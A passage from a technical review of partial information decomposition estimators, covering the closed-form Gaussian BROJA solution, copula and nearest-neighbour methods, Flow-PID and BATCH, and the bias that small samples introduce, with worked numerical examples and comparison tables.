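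They then applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had to notice when a repeatedly flashed image changed. The target was activity in the primary visual area and the sources were two higher areas, each summarised by its ten leading principal components (the uncorrelated directions with the largest variance). Redundancy was higher when the image changed than when it stayed the same, both in bits and as a share of the joint information. Rotating a source or target leaves the atoms unchanged, but dropping components can change them, because a component with little variance may carry much of the information.

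As of 2023, it had not been proven that a search over only Gaussian distributions finds the BROJA minimum, which is taken over all distributions with the required pairwise marginals. If some non-Gaussian distribution gave a lower value, the method would overestimate unique information and underestimate redundancy and synergy. Venkatesh and colleagues conjectured that none does.

*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) proved that when both source–target pairs are Gaussian, some joint Gaussian attains the minimum joint information among all distributions with those pairs. Replacing any such distribution with the joint Gaussian that has the same means and covariances leaves the pairs unchanged. A Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, and this applies to the errors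 in predicting the target from both sources. The replacement therefore leaves at least as much uncertainty about the target as the original did, so its joint information is no higher.

The proof requires only the two pairs to be Gaussian. If they are, the covariances give the correct redundancy and unique information even when the three variables are not jointly Gaussian. Synergy also depends on the true joint information, which the covariances may not determine.

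Zhao and colleagues also sped up the search with Thin-PID, an algorithm that projects only the block C instead of the full noise covariance. When both sources had more than 100 dimensions, Thin-PID was over ten times as fast as the earlier method.

### The closed form

*Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, October 2026) showed that no search is necessary. Its solution compares how much uncertainty each source leaves in each direction of the target.

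1. Compute Γ_X and Γ_Y, the covariances of the target that remain given X and given Y.
2. Solve the generalized eigenvalue problem Γ_Y v = λ Γ_X v. It has as many solutions as the target has dimensions, and they define new coordinates for the target in which both matrices are diagonal. In coordinate i, the remaining variance is 1 given X and λᵢ given Y. If λᵢ is greater than 1, X is the better source for that coordinate.
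3. In each coordinate, keep the smaller variance, 1 or λᵢ. Converting back to the original coordinates gives a matrix Γ*.
4. Read off the atoms:

```
U_X = ½ Σ log₂ λᵢ        over all λᵢ > 1
U_Y = ½ Σ log₂ (1/λᵢ)    over all λᵢ < 1
R   = ½ log₂ [ det Σ_M · det Γ* / (det Γ_X · det Γ_Y) ]
S   = ½ log₂ [ det Γ* / det Γ_XY ]
```

With a one-dimensional target there is only one eigenvalue, so either U_X or U_Y must be zero, as Barrett found. For a vector target, BROJA and MMI agree whenever no eigenvalue is above 1 or none is below 1, because one source is then at least as informative as the other in every direction of the target. Otherwise, MMI's redundancy and synergy each exceed BROJA's by the smaller of BROJA's two unique informations.

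The proof derives equal lower and upper bounds on the union information. For the lower bound, an observer of both sources, whatever their correlation, is no more uncertain in any direction than an observer of only X or only Y. Among all covariance matrices that satisfy this condition, Γ* has the largest determinant, so the joint information is at least ½ log₂(det Σ_M / det Γ*).

For the upper bound, Sheelo and colleagues construct a noisy measurement Z of the target that leaves exactly the uncertainty Γ*. Since Z is at least as informative as either source in every direction, a linear function of Z plus independent noise can reproduce X's relation to the target, and another can reproduce Y's. Together, these copies of X and Y carry no more information about the target than Z does, so the upper bound equals the value already obtained.

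In the numerical comparisons, the closed-form atoms differed from those of the two search methods by less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. When started at the closed-form solution, neither search found a minimum that was lower by more than rounding error.

The speed gain matters most for analyses that repeat the decomposition many times, such as those that correct for finite samples. Sheelo and colleagues analysed functional MRI responses of eight people to between 8,779 and 9,841 images each. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, each with 1,011 to 1,633 measurement points, and the target was a later visual area, hV4, in one hemisphere. The full analysis required 656 decompositions and took 14.5 minutes, or 3.9 minutes on a graphics processor. They project that Thin-PID would have taken about 21 days, based on one timed run per participant and target. A single decomposition took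 under a second on average, compared with about 45 minutes for Thin-PID.

Both hemispheres had unique information, which cannot happen under MMI. After correction for limited sampling, the source in the same hemisphere as the target had more unique information in 15 of the 16 comparisons. This fits the known anatomy, but Sheelo and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of speed, and they did not test whether the responses were Gaussian.

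The formulas also require inverting sample covariance matrices, which is possible only if the number of samples exceeds the dimension of the target plus that of the larger source. If all three variables are vectors of 4,096 activations, this requires more than 8,192 samples, and an accurate estimate needs many more. The matrices cannot be inverted at any sample size if a unit never changes or is an exact linear combination of others.

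Sheelo and colleagues recommend reducing the dimension or regularizing the covariance. Regularization often adds a small constant to every variance, which has the same effect on the covariance matrix as adding independent noise to every variable. If the original relation is noiseless and linear, the size of this constant determines the answer, much as bin width does.

### A worked example

Venkatesh and colleagues designed a two-dimensional example in which BROJA and MMI differ. The target consists of two independent standard normal variables, M₁ and M₂, and every noise term is independent with unit variance. With one adjustable gain set to 3, the sources are

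```
X₁ = 3M₁ + noise      X₂ = M₂ + noise
Y₁ = M₁ + noise       Y₂ = 3M₂ + noise
```

X measures M₁ well and M₂ poorly, and Y does the reverse. A reading with gain g leaves a variance of 1/(1 + g²), which is 1/10 for a gain of 3 and 1/2 for a gain of 1. Therefore

```
Γ_X = diag(1/10, 1/2)      Γ_Y = diag(1/2, 1/10)
λ₁ = (1/2)/(1/10) = 5      λ₂ = (1/10)/(1/2) = 1/5
```

Keeping the smaller variance in each direction gives Γ* = diag(1/10, 1/10), so the union information is ½ log₂ 100 = 3.32 bits. Each source alone carries ½ log₂ 20 = 2.16 bits, so the redundancy is 2.16 + 2.16 − 3.32 = 1.00 bit. Each source therefore has ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits of unique information, X about M₁ and Y about M₂. With both sources, the remaining variance is 1/11 in each direction, and the joint information is ½ log₂ 121 = 3.46 bits. The synergy is 3.46 − 3.32 = 0.14 bits.

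MMI redundancy depends only on the total information each source carries. Each carries 2.16 bits here, so under MMI all 2.16 bits are redundant, neither source has unique information, and the remaining 1.30 bits are synergy. This is more than nine times the synergy BROJA gives for the same covariance matrix.

The system consists of two unrelated parts, one for M₁ and one for M₂, so one check is to decompose them separately and add the results. Each part has a one-dimensional target, so both definitions give 0.50 bits of redundancy, 1.16 bits of unique information and 0.07 bits of synergy. The sums match BROJA's answer for the whole system. MMI lacks this property, called additivity, so combining the two parts into one target changes its answer.

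In a variant of this example, Venkatesh and colleagues rotate the directions that X measures. After a rotation of 90 degrees, X and Y measure the same variables with the same gains. Venkatesh and colleagues knew the correct answer only at the two ends of the rotation, but the closed form also gives the values in between. The table below gives redundancy and synergy in bits, in that order, separated by a slash.

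| Rotation of X | Unique information per source (BROJA) | BROJA | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.16 | 1.00 / 0.14 | 2.16 / 1.30 |
| 45° | 0.86 | 1.30 / 0.22 | 2.16 / 1.08 |
| 90° | 0 | 2.16 / 0.76 | 2.16 / 0.76 |

As the two sources become more alike, synergy rises under BROJA and falls under MMI. MMI redundancy stays constant because the rotation does not affect how much information each source carries. If a network's units changed this way during training, two analysts applying different measures to the same covariances could report opposite trends in synergy.

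### What covariances miss

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and symmetric around zero, and let the target be the sign of their product:

```
T = sign(X₁ · X₂)
```

This is a continuous version of xor. T is positive when the inputs have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. Given either input alone, T is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the two together determine it, so the true decomposition consists entirely of one bit of synergy. But T has zero covariance with each input. The product T·X₁ equals |X₁| times the sign of X₂, which averages to zero, and the same argument holds for X₂. The Gaussian fit therefore gives zero information, and more samples will not change that. Splitting each input into two bins at zero would give exactly the right answer.

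A Gaussian fit can also overestimate information. Suppose the target is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each source is the target plus independent noise of variance 0.01. Either source alone identifies the target almost without error, so the correct decomposition is very nearly one bit of redundancy and no synergy. The Gaussian formulas give 3.33 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy, although the target's entropy is only one bit. They assume a continuous target, for which less noise always means more information.

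If an analyst codes ten class labels as the numbers 0 to 9, the covariances depend on the order of the classes, which is usually arbitrary. A vector with a separate 0-or-1 entry for each class avoids this, but its entries always add up to one, so its covariance matrix cannot be inverted unless the analyst drops an entry.

Zhao and colleagues tested the covariance fit on continuous data with known atoms. They drew samples from joint Gaussians and passed each variable through an invertible nonlinear function, which leaves the true BROJA atoms unchanged. They then fitted a Gaussian to a million transformed samples. In all four of their systems, the fit underestimated redundancy and synergy and reversed which source had more unique information. The table gives the unique information of X before the slash and that of Y after it.

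| Dimensions of X, Y and target | Gaussian fit | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.29 / 0.76 | 1.46 / 0.58 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 0 / 1.19 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| 30, 10, 2 | 0 / 0.88 | 2.18 / 0 |
| 100, 60, 2 | 0 / 1.97 | 1.01 / 0 |

Zhao and colleagues chose the nonlinear functions themselves, so errors on real activations could be smaller. Still, the reversals show that a poor fit can make even the ranking of the sources wrong.

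### Tests on neural data

The best evidence for the approximation is Venkatesh and colleagues' simulation of neural spike counts. The target consists of two independent counts, each from a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with a mean of 2. Each source neuron keeps each event in these counts with probability 0.5, except that the researchers varied the probability of X keeping events from the first count. Each neuron also adds background spikes with a mean of 1.

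They computed the true BROJA atoms from the known discrete distribution and compared them with estimates from a Gaussian fit to a million samples. The estimates agreed closely with the true atoms over the range of probabilities they tried, and were more accurate than those from MMI. They concluded that the Gaussian method is reasonable for spike counts.

This conclusion is broader than the test supports. The counts are not Gaussian, but each neuron's average response is a linear function of the target, and covariances capture linear relations. The simulation therefore shows that the method tolerates discrete, skewed values, but it does not test a nonlinear relation.

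Lorenz and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with real recordings. They studied pairs of neurons in three datasets, where the targets were the loudness of a tone (high or low), the position of a mouse on a virtual track divided into 12 segments, and the identity of one of 399 sounds. In two of the three datasets, the Gaussian PID gave extremely low information values. Their simulations also showed that it can produce clearly spurious synergy or redundancy when stimuli are discrete. They recommend discrete PID for spiking activity and for experiments with discrete stimuli.

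The targets probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. A neuron in the hippocampus often fires at one place along a track. If that place is in the middle, the firing rate rises and then falls with position, so its covariance with position can be close to zero even though the neuron is highly informative. The identity of a sound has no natural numerical order. In the Poisson simulation, by contrast, the target was a pair of quantities, and the neurons responded in proportion to them.

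Lorenz and colleagues also report a case where the two approaches agree. They reanalysed an earlier study's recordings of magnetic fields from three human visual areas, made while participants saw a stimulus at varying angles. Both the signals and the angles were approximately Gaussian. After correction for limited sampling, the Gaussian estimates were very similar to discrete estimates with three bins per variable. But the redundancy and synergy were both small, and neither differed significantly from zero in the discrete analysis, so the case is only weak evidence that the methods would agree when synergy is substantial.

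### The Gaussian-copula transform

Some of these errors come from the distributions of the individual variables, and ranking the data can remove them. The Gaussian-copula transform sorts the N samples of a variable and replaces the value with rank r by

```
z = Φ⁻¹( r / (N + 1) )
```

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. The smallest samples become large negative numbers, the middle ones end up near zero, and the transformed variable has a normal distribution. The analyst then computes covariances from the transformed values. For continuous variables, the transform is an increasing function of each variable, so it changes neither the true mutual informations nor the true BROJA atoms. It changes only how well the covariances describe them.

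The improvement can be large when activations have heavy tails. Suppose two variables are jointly Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 2, with a correlation of 0.9, and a network outputs their exponentials. The mutual information is still 1.20 bits, but a few extreme values dominate the covariance and the correlation falls to 0.66, so the Gaussian formula gives 0.42 bits. Ranking undoes the exponential and restores 1.20 bits. It also undoes the flattening of a tanh unit and makes the result independent of the scale of each activation.

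For a one-dimensional continuous target, the transform also prevents the Gaussian formula from overstating mutual information. A lemma in the paper by Sheelo and colleagues implies that when the target is exactly Gaussian, the value computed from covariances never exceeds the true value, whatever the distribution of the source. This result assumes the distributions are known, so estimates from small samples can still be too high. The computed synergy is also not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true synergy, because synergy is a difference between mutual informations that the formula may underestimate by different amounts.

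Ranking cannot repair the sign-product example, because the fault there lies in the relation between the variables. To see this, replace the two-valued target with a continuous one:

```
T = sign(X₁ · X₂) · |Z|
```

Here X₁, X₂ and Z are independent standard normal variables. T is also standard normal, so the transform has nothing to correct. Every pair among T, X₁ and X₂ is independent and jointly Gaussian, so neither histograms nor pairwise scatter plots would reveal a problem. But the two inputs together determine the sign of T, which makes one bit of synergy. The Gaussian fit correctly gives zero redundancy and zero unique information, in line with the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, but it also gives zero synergy.

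The transform also fails for relations that rise and then fall, such as that between position and the firing of a neuron most active in the middle of a track, because ranking preserves the order of the values. It cannot make a two-valued target Gaussian either. ReLU units have a milder form of this problem because their zeros are tied, as in quantile binning, so the transformed variable keeps a large spike at one value. Breaking the ties at random would make its distribution normal but would add noise to all the tied samples.

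For sources and targets with many dimensions, ranking each coordinate separately does not make the vector jointly Gaussian, because two coordinates can each be normal while their joint distribution forms a ring or a cross. Making the vector jointly Gaussian requires a transformation that mixes coordinates, such as the normalizing flows that Zhao and colleagues train for this purpose.

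## Continuous estimators without the Gaussian assumption

Even after ranking, a Gaussian fit misses xor-like synergy and relations that rise and then fall. Estimators based on distances between samples, flexible models of dependence or neural networks can detect both, but they do not all estimate the same quantity. The nearest-neighbour methods below use I_min or another definition, shared exclusions, while the copula method, BATCH and Flow-PID aim to estimate BROJA.

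### Mutual information from nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published the standard nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information, known as KSG, in 2004. For each sample, it compares the density of nearby samples in the joint space with their density in each variable alone.

1. Define the distance between two samples as the larger of their distance in M and their distance in X. For each sample, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour.
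2. Count the samples within ε in M alone, ignoring X, and call this number n_M. Count those within ε in X alone and call this n_X. Both counts include the sample itself.
3. Average over all N samples:

```
I(M;X) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ ψ(n_M) + ψ(n_X) ⟩
```

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The result is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Each sample contributes roughly ln[kN / (n_M n_X)]. With 1,000 samples and k = 4, the contribution is about zero if 63 samples lie within ε in each variable, as expected under independence. If only 20 samples do, the contribution is about 3.3 bits.

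The neighbourhoods are small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse, so the analyst has to choose only k, not bins. Holmes and Nemenman (2019) explain in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* that a small k captures fine structure but increases the estimate's variance, while a large k smooths that structure away and usually underestimates the mutual information. They also note that no estimator can be unbiased for every continuous distribution. KSG works well for many distributions, but it assumes that the density hardly changes within a neighbourhood.

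Strong dependence violates this assumption. If M is almost a function of X, the samples lie along a ridge much thinner than the gaps between them. The counts cannot fall below k, so the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is 8.2 bits for 1,000 samples and k = 4. Raising this limit by one bit requires twice as many samples.

High dimensionality also violates this assumption. Suppose 1,000 samples fill a cube evenly. A smaller cube that holds four of them has edges 16% as long as the large cube's in three dimensions, 58% in ten and 87% in forty. In forty dimensions, a sample's nearest neighbours are therefore scattered across most of each variable's range. The activations of forty units may vary in far fewer than forty directions, which would make the problem milder.

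Repeated values also distort the estimate. Holmes and Nemenman drew 200 samples from two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.6, whose true mutual information is 0.32 bits. Over 20 independent datasets, the estimate with k = 1 was 0.32 ± 0.12 bits. They then bootstrapped one dataset, a common way to get error bars by resampling the data with replacement. This gave 1.32 ± 0.21 bits, because duplicated points look like very fine structure. They recommend splitting the data into non-overlapping parts instead. ReLU units pose a related problem even without resampling, since their many exact zeros put samples at distance zero from each other.

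### The shared-exclusions measure

Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, adapted KSG to estimate redundancy directly. They use a definition that Makkeh and colleagues had introduced for discrete variables. Imagine an observer who learns that X = x or Y = y is true, but not which of the two. The redundancy of one sample is the change this produces in the probability of the actual target value:

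```
r(m; x, y) = log₂ [ P(m | X = x or Y = y) / P(m) ]
```

The average over all samples is R, and the other atoms follow by subtraction.

R can be negative, as it is for xor. Suppose X = 0 and Y = 0, so M = 0. The statement "X = 0 or Y = 0" leaves three equally likely pairs, and only one of them gives M = 0, so learning it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 1/2 to 1/3. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so R = log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Neither source alone carries information about M, so each must have 0.585 bits of unique information to offset R, and the synergy is 0.415 bits. BROJA, MMI and I_min all give one bit of synergy for this system.

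A negative atom therefore means that the information in question is misleading on average. Schick-Poland, Makkeh and colleagues (2021), in *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables*, split the measure into an informative and a misinformative part:

```
r = log₂ [ 1 / P(x or y) ]  −  log₂ [ P(m) / P(m and (x or y)) ]
```

For XOR, the informative part is 0.415 bits and the misinformative part is 1 bit. The atoms computed from either part alone are never negative.

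This reading assumes an agent without memory. An agent who heard such statements many times would notice that they favor the wrong outcome and bet the opposite. Ehrlich and colleagues accept that negative atoms can be a distraction in time series, and suggest that analysts may set them to zero and adjust the others to restore the sums. For xor, this gives the usual 1 bit of synergy. When redundancy is negative, a positive co-information is also no longer the lower bound on synergy described earlier. In xor, the co-information is 1 bit and the shared-exclusions synergy is 0.415 bits.

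For continuous variables, the event "X = x or Y = y" has probability zero. Ehrlich and colleagues replace the probabilities with densities, written f:

```
r(m; x, y) = log₂ { [ f(m,x) + f(m,y) ] / [ f(m) · ( f(x) + f(y) ) ] }
```

The expression inside the logarithm is a weighted average of two ratios, f(m|x)/f(m) and f(m|y)/f(m), with weights proportional to f(x) and f(y). They computed the atoms of four systems by numerical integration. Each system has standard normal sources and a target with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. The table gives their results in bits, next to the BROJA values from the Gaussian formulas. Each cell lists redundancy, the unique information of X, the unique information of Y, and synergy, in that order.

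| Target, before noise | Shared exclusions | BROJA |
|---|---|---|
| X, where Y is identical to X | 6.64, 0, 0, 0 | 6.64, 0, 0, 0 |
| X, where Y is independent of X | 5.52, 1.12, −5.52, 5.52 | 0, 6.64, 0, 0 |
| The pair (X, Y) | 6.64, 0, 0, 6.64 | 0, 6.64, 6.64, 0 |
| X + Y | 0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 6.50 | 0.50, 0, 0, 6.64 |

In the second row, the target is a noisy copy of X, and Y is independent of both, yet the measure gives 5.52 bits of redundancy and the same amount of synergy. The ratio for Y is always 1, while the ratio for X is typically around 100. Averaging the two roughly halves the larger one, which removes about one bit, and the rest counts as redundant. Ehrlich and colleagues attribute this to incidental overlap between the possibilities that the two sources rule out. The 5.52 bits of synergy therefore don't show that the target combines X and Y.

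Estimating R from samples requires one change to KSG. The k neighbours must be close in M and close in at least one source, so the search region is a cross instead of a square. The formula is the same except that n_X is replaced by the number of samples within ε in at least one source. With k = 4, the estimates approached the known values in all four systems as the sample grew, most slowly for the pair and the sum. One reason is that KSG with k = 4 cannot return the pair target's 13.29 bits of joint information from fewer than about 35,000 samples. The sources were one-dimensional in all these tests and in Ehrlich and colleagues' application to a simulated energy system, which used 100,000 samples.

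The weights f(x) and f(y) depend on the units of measurement, which is a further problem that more data does not fix. Multiplying Y by a large constant lowers its density, so its weight goes to zero and R approaches I(M;X). Multiplying X instead moves R towards I(M;Y). In the second row of the table, R can therefore take any value between 0 and 6.64 bits. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and bias that feed a unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes R without changing the network's output.

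Standardising both sources removes that freedom, but the result still depends on the shape of their distributions. When Ehrlich and colleagues converted the variables to ranks between 0 and 1, the unique information of each source in the sum example went from 0.15 to −0.15 bits. Schick-Poland and colleagues had proved that a version unaffected by any invertible transformation exists, but their proof gives no way to compute it. Ehrlich and colleagues consider the choice of scale unavoidable and advise choosing one that suits the scientific question. Their estimator covers purely continuous variables, so a ReLU unit, which is partly discrete because of its zeros, would need a mixed version that they leave to future work.

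### Class labels as targets

Many studies of networks have continuous sources and a discrete target, such as a class label. Barà, Antonacci and colleagues (2024), in *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables*, use nearest neighbours to estimate I_min in this setting. For each sample of class m, their method finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour of the same class, in the joint space of the sources. It then counts the samples of any class within that distance, n. If N_m of the N samples belong to class m, the information that the sources provide about this class is

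```
I(M=m; X,Y) = ψ(N) − ψ(N_m) + ψ(k) − ⟨ ψ(n+1) ⟩
```

This is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the class's share among nearby samples and its share in the whole dataset. For a single source, the method repeats the counts within the same distance, using that source alone. It then computes I_min directly from these values.

Barà and colleagues' main test was the sign-product system, for which a Gaussian fit gives an estimate of zero information. They used uniformly distributed inputs and shifted the range of one, which moves the system from pure synergy to pure unique information. With only 300 samples and k = 5, the estimates averaged over 100 simulations followed the true atoms across all shifts.

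The bias was most visible in the joint information and the synergy, because estimating these requires finding neighbours in the space with the most dimensions. It grew with fewer samples, a larger k or a third source. When a class was rare, there were sometimes too few samples to compute an estimate. Each source in these simulations had only one dimension, so we can't infer from the good result at 300 samples how well the estimator would work for groups of many units.

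### Copulas

A copula describes how variables depend on each other after each has been replaced by its rank between 0 and 1. The exact BROJA atoms depend only on the copula. Pakman and colleagues write the copula density of three one-dimensional variables as a product:

```
c(m,x,y) = c(m,x) · c(m,y) · c(x,y | m)
```

The observed source–target pairs fix the first two factors. The third describes how the sources depend on each other given the target. Varying it produces every distribution in Δ, the set over which BROJA minimises. The method has four steps.

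1. Convert the data to ranks, fit several families of copulas to each source–target pair and keep the best.
2. Model the third factor as a Gaussian copula, which has a single correlation. A small neural network sets this correlation as a function of the target.
3. Train the network to minimise the information that X provides about M for an observer who already knows Y. This quantity is hard to compute exactly, so a second network provides an upper bound on it. The minimum is the estimate of X's unique information.
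4. Estimate the three mutual informations with further copulas and obtain the other atoms by subtraction.

The estimated unique information is too high if the search stops early, if the upper bound is loose, or if no Gaussian copula reaches the true minimum. If the mutual informations are correct, redundancy and synergy are then too low by the same amount. Errors in the fitted copulas can make the estimates too high or too low.

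Pakman and colleagues compared their estimates with the exact values for three Gaussian variables over a range of correlations and found excellent agreement. This test favours the method, because Gaussian copulas are the correct family there and the researchers supplied the source–target copulas instead of selecting them from data. The method can also detect synergy that a covariance matrix misses. In the continuous version of the sign-product example, the inputs correlate positively when the target is positive and negatively when it is negative. A correlation that varies with the target can approximate this pattern.

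All their tests used one-dimensional variables. They expect the method to extend to more dimensions, but a copula for two sources of 20 units each would involve hundreds of pairs.

### BATCH

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang et al., 2023) decomposes the information that images, sound and text provide about a label. Its BATCH method estimates BROJA for these high-dimensional sources by working on small batches of data. Neural networks assign a score to every combination of an X sample, a Y sample and a label in the batch. The method then repeatedly rescales this table of scores until it matches the two source–label distributions given by separately trained classifiers. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to minimize the joint information.

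As with the copula method, an incomplete search leaves the union information too high and the synergy too low. The classifiers add their own errors, and the constraints hold only within each batch. BATCH also requires a discrete target, or one that the analyst has first grouped into clusters.

### Flow-PID

Zhao and colleagues' method for high-dimensional data, Flow-PID, transforms the data until a Gaussian decomposition is appropriate. It uses normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks. Separate flows for X, Y and the target M are trained together so that the transformed pairs (M,X) and (M,Y) fit a Gaussian as closely as possible. A Gaussian BROJA solver then computes the atoms from the covariances.

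The transformation does not change the true values of the four atoms. X can be recovered exactly from f(X), so every mutual information stays the same. The flows also map each distribution in Δ to one that matches the transformed pairwise marginals, and the inverse flows map it back. This one-to-one mapping preserves joint information, so the minimum joint information is the same over both sets, and the atoms are therefore the same too.

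The transformation must act on each variable separately. Replacing the sources X and Y with X + Y and Y is also invertible and preserves the joint information. But if the target is X + Y, determining it requires both of the original sources and only the first of the new ones.

If the transformed pairs are still not Gaussian, the covariances describe the wrong distribution. Zhao and colleagues prove that the resulting error in a mutual information estimate is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the true distribution differs from the Gaussian one. Training reduces this divergence, which is why better flows give better estimates. But the analyst can't use it as an error bar, because computing its value would require knowing the entropy of the data.

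Flows cannot capture some relations, however long they are trained. A continuous invertible function of one variable must be increasing or decreasing, so for single units a flow has the same limits as the Gaussian-copula transform. Flow-PID can also miss synergy because its training uses only the pairwise distributions. In the example T = sign(X₁ · X₂) · |Z|, all the pairs are already Gaussian, so training has nothing to improve and Flow-PID gives zero synergy instead of one bit.

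The best evidence for Flow-PID comes from the systems where the plain Gaussian fit reversed the ranking of the sources. The table gives each result as estimate/true value, in bits.

| Dimensions of X, Y and target | Joint information | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.14 / 3.01 | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.18 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 3.32 / 4.34 | 2.36 / 2.96 | 0.45 / 0.58 |
| 100, 60, 2 | 4.95 / 7.29 | 4.34 / 5.71 | 0.25 / 0.57 |
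| 256, 256, 2 | 4.30 / 8.94 | 3.79 / 7.85 | 0.36 / 0.90 |
| 512, 512, 2 | 2.04 / 3.03 | 0.48 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.19 |

In every case, Flow-PID identified which source had more unique information, but its estimates of the amounts were less reliable. It recovered 48–76% of the joint information and 40–78% of the synergy. The largest shortfall was in the system with the most information, which was not the one with the most dimensions.

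Zhao and colleagues also made the data non-Gaussian in a way that is easy to reverse. They cubed each coordinate of X and took the cube root of each coordinate of Y and the target. These functions are increasing, so ranking each coordinate would undo them exactly, and a Gaussian-copula fit to the same million samples should come very close to the truth. The comparison did not include such a fit. It shows that Flow-PID improves on raw covariances, but showing an advantage over ranking would require a test with functions that mix coordinates.

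### BATCH and Flow-PID on labelled data

Zhao and colleagues also compared the two methods on synthetic data with a discrete label and 100-dimensional sources. They built the label from hidden variables, and expected redundancy when both sources contained those variables, unique information when only one did, and synergy when the variables were split between the two. Flow-PID came closer to the reference value each time. For redundancy, Flow-PID gave 0.51 bits and BATCH gave 0.29, against a reference of 0.58. For synergy, Flow-PID gave 0.30 bits and BATCH gave 0.15, against a reference of 0.56. On the synergy dataset, both methods also gave a little over 0.1 bits of redundancy, where the reference was zero.

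These reference values are not exact atoms. Zhao and colleagues trained models to predict the label and converted their accuracy into information with the formula

```
I(M;X,Y) ≤ log₂(accuracy) + H(M)
```

They treated this upper limit as the true total and divided it according to how they had built the label. The limit can be far too high. With two equally common classes and 75% accuracy, it is 0.58 bits, but if the chance of error is 25% on every input, the sources carry only 0.19 bits.

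The division is questionable as well. A label that depends on one hidden variable from each source is not necessarily purely synergistic. For example, if the label is the sign of the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, BROJA gives 0.28 bits of redundancy and 0.72 bits of synergy. So the redundancy that both methods found in the synergy dataset could be real.

On real data, Flow-PID's atoms can add up to more than the entropy of the target, which is certainly an error. Zhao and colleagues applied it to 10,000 images with yes-or-no questions, taking the image and the question as sources and the answer as the target. It gave 0.22 bits of redundancy, 0.26 bits of unique information and 0.76 bits of synergy. Synergy was the largest atom, as they had expected, but the total of 1.24 bits exceeds the one bit of entropy that a yes-or-no answer can have. For a dataset of sarcastic and sincere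 remarks, the atoms for sound and text add up to 1.88 bits. The likely cause is that the Gaussian formulas treat the two-valued label as continuous, which no invertible function can correct. Zhao and colleagues present the higher totals as an advantage over BATCH, whose totals they consider too low for the accuracy that models reach on these datasets.

### How much information a sample can establish

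An estimate can exceed what the data justify even when the target is continuous. McAllester and Stratos proved that a lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples cannot exceed the order of ln N if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution.

The proof starts from the fact that N distinct samples could have come from a distribution with infinitely many values or from one with 10N² equally likely values, which would produce a repeat only about 5% of the time. The second distribution has entropy ln(10N²), and a variable cannot share more information than its own entropy, so a bound that is valid for both distributions has to stay below ln(10N²). With 10,000 samples, this limit is about 30 bits, and doubling the data raises it by two bits.

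Practical bounds often limit the estimate to lower values. InfoNCE, a common neural estimator, trains a network to pick out a sample's true partner among K candidates, and its estimate cannot exceed log₂ K, or seven bits with 128 candidates. Gaussian fits and Flow-PID can give higher estimates because they assume a form for the distribution, so any excess over the limit depends on that assumption. The limit matters most when the target is a large vector of activations and hardly matters for a ten-class label, which carries at most 3.3 bits.

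Even a valid lower bound on mutual information would not give a lower bound on synergy. Under MMI, synergy is the joint information minus the larger single-source information. Suppose these are 3.0 and 2.5 bits, so the true synergy is 0.5 bits. Lower bounds of 2.8 and 1.5 bits are both valid, but their difference is 1.3 bits, which overestimates the synergy. Lower bounds of 2.2 and 2.4 bits are also valid, but they give a negative synergy. A lower bound on synergy requires a lower bound on the joint information and an upper bound on the larger single-source information, and neural lower bounds do not provide the upper bound.

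A ceiling on the estimator can reduce the estimated synergy to zero. If the joint information is 14 bits, the better source alone provides 9 bits, and the estimator cannot exceed 8 bits, both estimates may be 8 bits. The estimated synergy is then zero instead of 5 bits.

BROJA redundancy has the same weakness, since it equals I(M;X) minus the unique information of X. A lower bound on the first term gives a lower bound on the redundancy only when combined with an upper bound on the second. The method of Pakman and colleagues gives such an upper bound if the source–target copulas are correct. But MMI redundancy is the smaller of the two single-source mutual informations, so lower bounds on both are enough to give a lower bound on it.

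## Bias from limited samples

Most of the examples so far used known distributions or very large samples. Recordings of activations are often much smaller, and a plugin estimate of information from a small recording is usually too high. This upward bias is largest for synergy, so a system that is mainly redundant, or that carries no information, can look synergistic.

### How chance looks like information

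Suppose a binary target equals 1 in four of eight samples, and an unrelated binary source also equals 1 in four of them. If both equal 1 in exactly two samples, the observed frequencies show no dependence, and the plugin estimate of mutual information is zero. This happens in 51% of random arrangements. In 46%, both equal 1 in one or three samples, and the estimate is 0.19 bits. In the remaining 3%, both equal 1 in either no samples or four, and the estimate is one bit. The average estimate is 0.11 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

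Too many coincidences and too few both raise the estimate, so the errors do not cancel. Averaging over thousands of unrelated pairs of units reduces the variance but still gives 0.11 bits instead of zero.

Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, calculated the average error for discrete variables. If the target has S values, the source has R values and every combination can occur, the leading term is

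```
bias of I(M;X) ≈ (S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2)  bits
```

The product (S − 1)(R − 1) is the number of table entries that can still vary once the row and column totals are known. Each adds about 0.72/N bits to the bias. For the eight samples above, the formula gives 0.09 bits, close to the exact 0.11.

### Why synergy suffers most in discrete data

The joint information treats the two sources as one variable with R² values, so R² takes the place of R in the formula. With S = R = 4 and N = 128, the biases are

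```
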